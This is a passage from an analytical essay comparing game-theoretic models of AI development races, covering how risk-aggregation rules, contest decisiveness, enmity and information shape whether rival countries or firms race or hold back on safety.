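The two results are compatible because they describe different columns of the weakest-link matrix. If c rises from 10 to 1,000 while g stays at 7, a country still gains 7 by joining a race, but it now loses 993 instead of 3 by starting one. The cancellation depends on the rule, since under summation a country that joined the race would add 500 of harm to gain 7, and would do better to hold back.

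These comparisons hold the harm of a joint race at 10 under both the weakest-link and summation rules, but one could instead hold the harm of a single racer at 10. Two racers would then cause 20 of harm under summation, and with g at 7 the game would be a harmony game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The right version depends on whether the estimate of danger covers the whole race or each project separately, as with Gan's two ways of counting labs. Either way, a country should race only if g exceeds the harm its own racing would add.

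The rules also differ in how much the two countries lose in total when only one races. Since g only moves from one country to the other, their combined loss is 2h, which is 20 under the weakest-link rule, 10 under summation and zero under best-shot. In the best-shot game, the pair does as well when one country races as when both hold back, and the countries disagree only about which of them should hold back.

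### Risks that fall between the rules

Real risks may split less neatly than 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a restrained project has a 2% risk of failure and a racing project a 20% risk. The last column below gives the first racer's share of the total increase in risk.

| Which failures suffice | How failures are related | Nobody races | One races | Both race | First racer's share |
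|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either project's | Common threshold | 2% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Either project's | Independent | 4.0% | 21.6% | 36% | 55% |
| Nothing less than both | Independent | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | 9% |
| Nothing less than both | Common threshold | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0% |

A share of 100% gives the weakest-link game, and a share of 0% gives the best-shot game. If projects fail independently and either failure is enough to cause a disaster, the game is close to summation but slightly closer to the weakest link than to the best shot. This game is a harmony game if g is below 45% of c, a prisoner's dilemma if g is above 55% of c, and a stag hunt in the narrow band between them. Kunreuther and Heal's airline example has a narrow stag-hunt band for the same reason.

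The band widens as racing becomes more dangerous. If a racing project has an 80% risk, the first racer's share rises to 83%, and the game is a stag hunt whenever g is between 17% and 83% of c. So two projects with independent failures can still face something close to a weakest-link game if each is so dangerous that, once one races, the other can reduce the total risk only slightly by holding back.

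### The same pattern outside AI

The link between rules and games predates the AI race. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, found it in engineering, where several people each look after one part of a system. In the all-or-nothing model mentioned earlier, making a part work takes a fixed amount of effort. Hausken reports that series systems frequently correspond to a coordination game, summation systems to a prisoner's dilemma, and parallel systems to chicken or the *battle of the sexes*, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it.

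A small example, which is not Hausken's, shows why. Suppose a working system is worth 10 to each of two people, and making an effort reduces that person's payoff by 7. In a series system, each gets 3 if both make the effort, and anyone who makes it alone loses 7, so this is a stag hunt. In a parallel system, one person's effort is enough, and each would rather get 10 while the other makes the effort. If each effort instead adds 5 to the system's value for each person, neither will make the effort, although both would be better off if both did. The 7 saved by making no effort corresponds to g.

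Hausken's word "frequently" matters because the cost of effort can change the game. If effort costs 4, both people make the effort under summation, and there is no dilemma.

At a cost of 12, the example stops resembling the race. Nobody makes the effort, and nobody should, since even a perfectly reliable system is worth only 10 to each person. In the race with g at 12, both countries would still prefer joint restraint, because neither gains anything from the other when both race, whereas people who both skip the effort each save 12. The model of Abraham and colleagues therefore can't produce a case in which both countries are better off racing, because it treats AGI as equally valuable whenever it arrives. If AGI brought large benefits to both countries and racing brought them sooner, the countries would keep part of the gain even if both raced, and they might reasonably prefer that to joint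 restraint.

*Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* (Makino, Akai and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Hausken's model on students at Niigata University in Japan. Each student had 20 tokens per round and could spend some on a machine, which worked 20% of the time with no spending and 90% of the time with six tokens. When two students were paired, each received 25 more tokens if their joint system worked. The series version has two equilibria: both spend nothing and the system works 4% of the time, or both spend six tokens and it works 81% of the time. The parallel version has equilibria in which one student spends six tokens and the other free-rides, and one in which both spend a little. Chicken has no such compromise, because each player has only two choices.

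For the first 30 rounds the students didn't know how spending affected reliability, and for the last 30 they did. Systems of both kinds became more reliable once the students knew, even though the students spent less. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the informed rounds always came second. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about models of AI races, including the RAND model, that assume both sides know the risks.

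Political scientists and economists had already questioned whether every public-good problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, argued that chicken and several other games also occur, and that the details decide which one applies. Arce and Sandler treat the way contributions combine as the deciding detail for problems between countries. Their results also show that the same type of rule can produce different games. The earlier chicken example, where a first contribution is worth 3 and a second adds only 1, comes from a weaker-link good, which one might expect to produce a stag hunt. In another of their weaker-link examples, where returns diminish less, both countries contributing the maximum is an equilibrium.

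The surprising result comes from the measure used for the race. If one of two contributors drops out, the group loses 1 of the 4 units they produced together. The first defector causes only a quarter of the total harm, so the example falls on the best-shot side.

Arce and Sandler also vary the number of countries and their costs. Adding a third country to the chicken example creates new equilibria in which all three contribute and do much better, but this depends on Arce and Sandler's numbers, which make a third matching contribution worth three times as much as the second. A more general result is that halving one country's cost removes the equilibrium in which that country free-rides, so the countries have less to argue about.

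### Choosing again each round

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, in which case the countries collect interim returns from the AI they have. If each country has to keep to its original choice, any extra interim return from racing adds to g. With p at 0.9, the countries collect interim returns for nine rounds on average. If g is 7 and c is 10, an extra return of only 0.34 per round makes it worthwhile to race against a restrained rival. Ordinary commercial profits can therefore stop the game from being a stag hunt if AGI is far enough away.

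Restraint becomes easier if the countries can react to each other. Under a *grim trigger*, both hold back until one races, and then both race for good. A country that breaks the agreement gets its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. Otherwise, both end up racing. Without interim returns, Abraham and colleagues' condition for joint restraint to hold reduces to (1 − p)g < c. With g at 12 and c at 10, the single game is a prisoner's dilemma, but joint restraint can hold under the grim trigger if p is above one sixth.

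This works only if each country can see what the other did and the threat is credible. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country whose rival always races would rather race than hold back. That is true under the weakest-link rule, but in a game of chicken that country would do better to hold back, and its rival knows this. Rivals in a best-shot race would need a different punishment.

Repetition also doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper on the United States and China, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Root finds that repeated play, the prospect of AGI-based "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all strengthen the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such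 as misuse and misalignment.

### Unequal rivals and rivals that can see each other

The matrices above assume two identical countries that choose at the same moment. Suppose instead that one country has a competitive gain of 12 and the other a gain of 4, with c still at 10. The first country races under every rule. Under the weakest-link rule, this leads the second to race too, although it would have preferred that both hold back, and both suffer the harm of 10. The second country holds back under the other two rules, which halves the harm under summation and prevents it under best-shot.

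The order of moves also matters, as it did in Varian's model. With g at 7, a country that visibly moves first can get both countries to hold back in the weakest-link game, but in the best-shot game it would race and leave the other to hold back. Real projects also choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to race, and that can change the outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh's model provides the most important exception to the claim that a firm never gains from restraint against a racer under the weakest-link rule. In the model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger depends only on the more capable one. When the risk is low, both firms prefer a joint race, because profits grow as both advance. At intermediate risk, racing and *pacing*, which means keeping capabilities level with safety, are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer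 an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The single-round game has no leader, so it leaves out the possibility that a firm that is ahead slows down, accepting a smaller lead in return for a period of safety. In an example at intermediate risk, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, and at a sufficiently higher risk it would be more profitable than racing from the start.

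## Why a shared danger may fail to restrain rivals

A leader that slows down gives up part of its lead, which hurts its chances more when even a small lead is likely to bring victory. If a slight edge decides the race, two projects that both badly want to avoid a catastrophe may still run a large risk of causing one. Polborn shows this by adding a prize for winning to the common threshold described earlier. The danger still depends only on the boldest project, but boldness now also improves a project's chance of winning.

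### A contest beside a hidden threshold

Each project chooses a level of recklessness, x. For AI, Polborn thinks of x as how much a developer allows its system to do independently. The projects choose at the same time, without knowing where the threshold lies. If the highest x reaches it, every project gets −1. Otherwise one project wins a prize worth π and the rest get 0. With two projects, A wins with probability

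x_A^α / (x_A^α + x_B^α),

where α measures how decisive an advantage is. If A is 10% more reckless than B, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

Suppose project B is more reckless than project A. B's level of recklessness already sets the risk, so A can move up to that level without adding any danger, and every step improves A's chance of winning. No project therefore gains by staying below the highest level, and in equilibrium they all choose the same level, even if some care much less about the prize than others.

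Each project must weigh the added danger of exceeding the common level against a better chance of winning. The project that values the prize most is the first to find the extra danger worthwhile. Whether a common level is an equilibrium therefore depends only on whether that project wants to exceed it.

Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. If B has dropped every restriction, A can't reduce the risk by keeping some of its own, and would only make itself less likely to win. Even if the projects reach the best equilibrium, as Hirshleifer expected of his islanders, that equilibrium can be very dangerous.

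### How much risk the best equilibrium carries

In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. With N projects, the lowest risk that an equilibrium can have is

R = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)],

where π is the value of the prize to the project that wants it most. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, so π = 0.1, and there are two projects. If α is 3, the second term in the square brackets is 4 × 1.05/0.3, or 14, and the risk is 1/15, or 6.7%. If α is 30, that term is 1.4 and the risk is 1/2.4, or 41.7%.

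The projects can't settle on a safer level because each would gain by becoming slightly more reckless. Suppose both are running a risk of 1%. If one becomes 1% more reckless, the risk rises to 1.01%, which lowers that project's expected payoff by about 0.0001. With α at 3, its chance of winning rises by about three quarters of a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.0007. So it takes the step, and its rival follows. At a risk of 6.7%, the loss from another such step equals the gain.

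This leaves both projects worse off. A project with π = 0.1 would accept a risk of at most 9% in exchange for certain victory, yet when α is 30 it runs a risk of 41.7% for an even chance of winning. Its expected payoff is −0.39 when α is 30 and −0.02 when α is 3, both below the 0 it would get if it lost the contest but survived.

A project that hardly values the prize can still face a higher risk if its rival values it more. When α is 3 and the prize is worth only 0.01 to both projects, the best equilibrium has a risk of 0.7%. If the prize is worth 0.01 to one and 0.1 to the other, the risk rises to 6.7%.

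Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which corresponds to a π of zero. According to the history that Polborn cites, Compton later set a limit of about three in a million, and the work continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, since the designers of an early hydrogen bomb misjudged one ingredient and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they expected. But suppose three in a million was the most that Compton would have risked for certain victory. If the leaders of two rival programmes both had that limit, and α were 30, the formula would still give a risk of more than 22 in a million.

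These results depend on the projects choosing simultaneously. Suppose A could publicly and irrevocably limit itself to a level with a 0.01% risk before B chose. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, B's best reply would carry a risk of only about 0.07%, because that would be enough to beat A almost every time. (This calculation is not Polborn's.) A's expected payoff would be slightly less than 0, which is better than −0.02. So A would gain by conceding the race if B could rely on the concession, but without a way to bind itself, A would want to catch up again.

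Polborn also assumes that recklessness has no drawback apart from the danger. If greater recklessness required an expensive investment, a project that cared much less about the prize might stay behind, so a very decisive contest would no longer guarantee maximal recklessness.

### Why two rivals are the worst case

With π at 0.1, the formula gives these risks for the best equilibrium:

| Number of projects | α = 3 | α = 30 |
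|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

In this example, a single project would run no risk because it would have nobody to beat. A second project creates competition, but each additional project makes it less likely that a little extra recklessness will decide who wins. A catastrophe is equally bad for each project no matter how many others it destroys, whereas with ordinary pollution, each polluter bears a smaller share of the damage it does as the group grows.

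A small effect works in the other direction, because each of ten projects has only a 10% chance of the prize and so has slightly less to lose if the world ends. Two rivals are still the worst case as long as π is at most 1, which Polborn considers a mild condition. A project with π above 1 would give up certain survival for equal chances of the prize and a catastrophe.

The result also depends on the common threshold. If ten projects each ran a 2.6% risk and their failures were independent, the total risk would be 23%, although the projects might then choose different levels of risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals, using a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety.

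### A loss that cancels out

In Polborn's model a project that goes further than its rivals at least has to consider the extra danger. In the race that Tan describes, as mentioned earlier, the size of the catastrophe drops out of the decision altogether. The game ends when one of two countries deploys its AGI, at a cost of I. With probability q the AGI is safe and the leader receives its whole value, V. Otherwise each country loses D. The two countries therefore expect:

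- leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I;
- follower: −(1 − q)D.

The term (1 − q)D appears in both lines, so leading is better whenever qV is greater than I.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, q is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is −128 and the follower's is −200. Each country would prefer that nobody deployed, but if one of them is going to deploy, each would rather be the one that does. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs fall to −1,928 and −2,000, and leading is still better by 72.

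With the original numbers, leading beats following once V exceeds 10, but deploying is better for the leader than a world without AGI only once V exceeds 260. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region. Raising D to 10,000 moves the upper end to 2,510 and leaves the lower end at 10. At the original D, deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together only if V exceeds 510, because a catastrophe strikes both.

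Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the damage from a war counts against attacking and doesn't cancel out. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains the AI case similarly in the university's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Since a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out of the race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

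If a country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a larger D makes it more eager to deploy. Suppose A thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and B's has only 70%. Leading is then better by 172 instead of 72, and by 1,072 if D is 10,000. Tan calls the added amount a "saviour premium" and sees this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Both countries may reason this way, though they can't both be right. If A thought B's AGI had a 90% chance of being safe, A would do better to wait.

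### What if the rival might hold back?

Tan's comparison assumes that if A doesn't deploy now, B will. Suppose instead that there is a probability h that B also waits if A does, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. With the original numbers, A's gain from deploying is

qV − I − h(1 − q)D = 72 − 200h.

The loss no longer cancels out. A should wait if it thinks B is more than 36% likely to wait. If D is 10,000, that threshold falls to 3.6%. The size of the catastrophe matters unless h is exactly zero.

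B doesn't have to hold back permanently, either. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer as research continues, but the comparison between leading and following assumes a fixed deployment date. If A's waiting led B to deploy a year later, with a 95% chance of safety, B would take the whole prize, but A would expect to lose 50 instead of the 128 it expects to lose by deploying now.

The game also ends with the first deployment, so a second one can't add danger. Suppose instead that both countries are ready, B is certain to deploy today, and A would have an even chance of the prize if it deployed too. If a shared flaw would make both systems fail together, A adds no danger and gains 32 by deploying. If their failures are independent, A's deployment raises the total risk from 20% to 36% and lowers its expected payoff from −200 to −336, and any D above 150 would keep A out.

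The loss cancels out of A's decision only when A's choice can't change the chance of suffering it. The RAND model doesn't meet this condition, because the rival may still hold back.

The same distinction affects Tan's prediction that "warning shots" (disasters small enough to survive) will do little to slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. Tan reasons that a higher estimate of D changes nothing when D cancels. But if a warning shot convinced A that D was 10,000 instead of 1,000, A would need much less confidence in B's restraint for waiting to be the better choice.

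### Rivals that can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which is not the paper described earlier, models two firms that respond to each other. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, after which it can still earn money from what it has built. The danger ends when both have stopped. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

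If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than the point where a firm would no longer gain by going on alone, even if its rival stayed at its current level. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. A higher hazard makes this limit come earlier, so the danger does restrain both firms in this case. The same kind of limit exists when each active firm adds its own risk.

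Slow detection can undo this. A firm that stops first falls behind, and remains in danger, until its rival notices. In one numerical example, racing firms suffer a disaster after one unit of time on average. An endless race can sustain itself if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. That delay is very long, so a lack of trust may be the greater obstacle. If detection takes two units on average, the formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is the kind that would ever stop. If they put that chance between about 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.

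There is some evidence that h isn't zero for AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was open to advocating a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

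### Paying to break the cancellation

Tan's remedies change the payoffs to make leading less attractive. Under one, a country would post a deposit before deploying AGI and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower would pay nothing, so this cost wouldn't cancel out when a country compared leading with following. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D, or 2,000 with the original numbers, to prevent every deployment that leaves the two countries worse off in total.

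That figure seems too high for Tan's rule. The formula assumes the deposit is forfeited only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example, whereas under the rule it is forfeited after any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 400 would have the same effect, and anything above 72 would stop deployment when V is 100. Even so, a deposit in proportion to the end of the world is not feasible, as Tan acknowledges. Tan expects deposits to work best against serious but survivable disasters, and argues that smaller deposits would still help.

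The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a fraction S of the AGI's value, coming second is less disastrous and countries have less reason to rush deployment. In the example, S would have to be 49% to align the countries' decisions with their joint interest. The larger D is, the closer S has to be to one half. Such a promise is hardest to enforce in the races that make it necessary, because the winner would have to hand over the share when, by Tan's own assumption, it would dominate its rival militarily and economically.

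### Who is the most reckless player?

Under the weakest-link rule, a policy has to affect the most reckless project, and researchers disagree about which project is likely to be the most reckless. In Polborn's model, it is the one that wants the prize most.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead looks at which rival is behind. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and deploying one step below that limit has a 1% chance. A laggard must deploy at its limit to have even a basic version. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally capable at a risk of only 1%.

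According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard cuts corners while it is behind only if the rivals are highly adversarial and it is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard is far behind, it deploys a risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. Helping a laggard could therefore make everyone safer or less safe, depending on how hostile the rivals are. Reducing the hostility never increases the risk in this model.

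Danger does restrain the states here, because each deployment brings its own risk. In an example with low hostility, both states hold back from deploying at their limits if doing so carries a risk above about 20%, but always deploy at their limits if the risk is below about 17%. Safety research that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, whereas a much larger improvement would make it safer.

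Neither greed nor desperation is necessary for recklessness. The unilateralist's curse, mentioned earlier, can arise even among people who all want what is best for everyone, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If an action is in fact harmful, and each person independently has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it good, the probability that somebody acts is

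1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose an action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a beneficial one. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Adding participants always makes this problem worse, whereas in Polborn's model rivals are more careful when there are more than two of them.

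The paper gives the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed.

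Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence and reasoning where they can. If they can't, each should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, since their own decision only matters in that case. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of two people should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. This advice works for people who share a goal, but a project that expects to win a prize has a reason to ignore it.

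Underestimating the danger can have much the same effect in a race as valuing the prize more highly. In Polborn's example with two projects, π at 0.1 and α at 3, the best equilibrium has a risk of 6.7%. If one project values the prize twice as much, the risk rises to 12%. If both value it equally but one believes the danger is half its true level, that project goes twice as far before the risk seems too high. Its better-informed rival follows, and the true risk is 13.3%.

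## When only the winner's safety counts

In Polborn's contest, every project deploys its system, so the boldest project determines the danger even if it loses. In other races, the first advanced AI might change the world so decisively, for good or ill, that nobody ever deploys a second one. A loser's carelessness would then add no danger directly, although fear of losing to it might still make the winner hurry.

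The short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that only the winner's safety counts. Many later papers on AI races build on this model.

### A careless loser and a hurried winner

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is *enmity*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

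Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that if a careless team causes a disaster before the leader finishes, that team has won the race. The assumption that only the winner's safety counts therefore rules out only a disaster from a later system, after the first one has turned out safe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3. If the leader took every precaution, the runner-up could overtake it with any safety level below 0.7. The leader has to give up some safety to stay in front, the runner-up can then cut further, and this continues until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. At that point, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. If e is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The runner-up could still overtake by dropping just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing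 so. It values the leader's success at half its own, so a 60% chance that the leader wins safely is worth as much to it as a 30% chance of winning safely itself.

The runner-up's AI never runs, so its lack of safety adds nothing to the 70%. But without a runner-up, the leader would have taken every precaution.

Making defeat less painful should lower enmity and therefore the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. In the example with e at 1, suppose the winner gives away half, and every team values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it wins and keeps. The effective enmity falls to 0.56, and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.49 despite the donation, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to 0.22. However, a winner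 might be powerful enough to break its pledge.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which the teams know more or less about each other. With μ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
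| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every column. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, although the order of the other two cases can reverse when both μ and e are low.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that in the model even the slightest lead guarantees a win. In their version, luck also affects who wins. If luck matters enough, it is often safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own, because rivals that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

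### How likely must a catastrophe be?

In August 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the winner-only assumption to challenge the common belief that each side would want to race no matter what the other did, even if both feared the result.

In the post's model, two sides decide whether to build a superintelligence. Racing means building one, and restraint means not building at all. A safe winner gains W and its rival loses W. A catastrophe costs each side D, and the winner's system causes one with probability p. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so W cancels out on average. One side's expected payoffs are:

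| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Race | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because the chance of catastrophe is p either way. If the rival shows restraint, racing is better only if p is below W/(W + D). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good (D = 9W), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

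Suppose W is 10 and D is 90. If p is 5%, a side that races alone expects to gain 5, so it is tempted to race. If p is 20%, it expects to lose 10, so it would rather hold back as long as its rival does.

These payoffs have the same form as the weakest-link version of the RAND race, with g = (1 − p)W and c = pD. This is because a side that shows restraint never builds anything, so a lone racer is certain to win. If both sides race, the winner is equally dangerous whichever side it is, so the second racer adds no danger beyond what the first brings.

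The post also notes that the penalty for losing doesn't affect where the game changes, because a side that races against a restrained rival can't lose the race. That is correct, but a larger penalty still makes joint restraint harder to reach. With p at 20%, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. Raising the penalty from 10 to 30 would raise that threshold to 62%. If there were no penalty and p were below about 5%, both sides would do better in a joint race than under joint restraint, so there would be no dilemma.

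According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which would be enough for a stag hunt if D is more than 9W. But the ratio of D to W matters as much as p, and it depends on personal preferences. One reader replied that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If a leader wanted victory as much as they feared catastrophe, p would have to be above 50% for a stag hunt.

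### When the loser switches its system on too

Suppose the loser also runs its AI, which has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The post's author acknowledges in a comment that restraint can then be the best choice whatever the rival does, and that the point at which this becomes true depends on how dangerous the loser's system is. The thresholds below are not from the post.

If a side's rival is racing and the rival's system is going to fail, the side's own choice makes no difference. If the rival's system is going to be safe, the side loses W by holding back and pD on average by racing, because its own system may fail and otherwise it is as likely to win as to lose. It should therefore hold back if p is above W/D, which is 11.1% when D = 9W. With a lone racer, there is still only one system that can fail, so the other threshold stays at 10%.

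| Chance that a system fails (D = 9W) | Only the winner's system runs | Both run, independent failures | Both run, failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% to 11.1% | stag hunt | stag hunt | stag hunt |
| Above 11.1% | stag hunt | harmony game | stag hunt |

With W at 10, D at 90 and p at 20%, each side's expected loss when both race is 18 if only the winner's system runs and 32.4 if both systems run and fail independently. A side that holds back while its rival races has an expected loss of 26 in both cases. Racing is therefore better in the first case, but holding back is better in the second, even for a side that is certain its rival won't stop.

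If the systems always fail together, the second one adds no danger, and the game is a stag hunt again. If their failures are partly correlated, the threshold for p is W/((1 − ρ)D), where ρ is the correlation from the model by Choi and colleagues. With ρ = 0.5 and D = 9W, p has to be above 22% before a side should hold back against a racing rival. With the same D and ρ above about 0.89, no value of p is high enough. In their own model of when firms deploy, Choi and colleagues similarly find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the rivals' technologies are more alike.

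The same reasoning applies when the loser might give up. If there is a 50% chance that it would still run its system, the threshold is again 22%. Rivals therefore have less reason to hold back if they expect the race to end when the first project finishes than if they expect the loser to carry on.

Emery and colleagues also let the loser's system matter, but in their model this makes the race more dangerous. The overall risk depends on a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, and for plausible weights it rises as the loser's weight grows. They argue that this happens because losers are often less capable teams that cut more corners, and because each side relies on the other's precautions. However, the weights always add up to one, so giving the loser's system more weight gives the winner's less. A second system therefore dilutes the effect of the first, whereas it would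 add a danger of its own if failures were independent.

### Four strategic worlds

A side that shows restraint in the LessWrong model has no chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets it stay in the running. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing, with no risk. The combinations of choices that are stable define four "worlds":

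- in Preemption, both race;
- in Trust, both pause or both race, as in a stag hunt;
- in Safe Harmony, both pause;
- in Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The model follows the winner-only rule, as its appendix makes clear. If s is a state's own safety, s′ its rival's and C the cost of catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win, then the state's expected payoff is

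P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − e) − (1 − s′)C].

Here e means the same as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and the paper calls it the winner's advantage. A state's safety counts only if that state wins. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that a loser might in reality go on to build its own superintelligence.

The formula also shows that a "pause" in this model is milder than the moratorium in the paper's argument. Pausing here means accepting delay for safety. If both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and does so safely.

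If the winner takes everything and a small lead counts for a lot (the paper's σ is 0.1), the formulas give these worlds:

| Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

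Trust covers a wide range when the states are evenly matched. If only one of them races, it has an 82% chance of winning, so the total risk is 12.3%, compared with 15% if both race. The first racer therefore creates 82% of the danger present when both race, which makes the game close to the weakest-link version.

When the winner-only rule applies to equal rivals and restraint carries no risk, the first racer's share of the danger is its chance of winning. If racing barely improves that chance, the share is close to 50%, as under summation. If racing guarantees victory, the share is 100%, as in the LessWrong model. In the RAND example, a lone racer comes first 60% of the time, so under this rule it would cause 6 of the 10 units of harm. With g at 7, this would make the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

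Subversion shows that a state can benefit from pausing while its rival races. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, and the total risk is 5.7%. If both raced, the risk would be 15%. The frontrunner does better to pause, because it still wins most of the time and those wins are all safe.

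The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas somebody always wins, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict. For evenly matched states, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers one threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to about 2.2, because cutting safety then gives less of an advantage. A less decisive contest has a similar effect in Polborn's model.

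The paper argues that governments now see a loss of control as more costly, which would move them towards the safer worlds. Its evidence includes the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. These are good signs of growing concern, but C is a ratio, so a government that now fears superintelligence more but also wants it more may have the same C as before.

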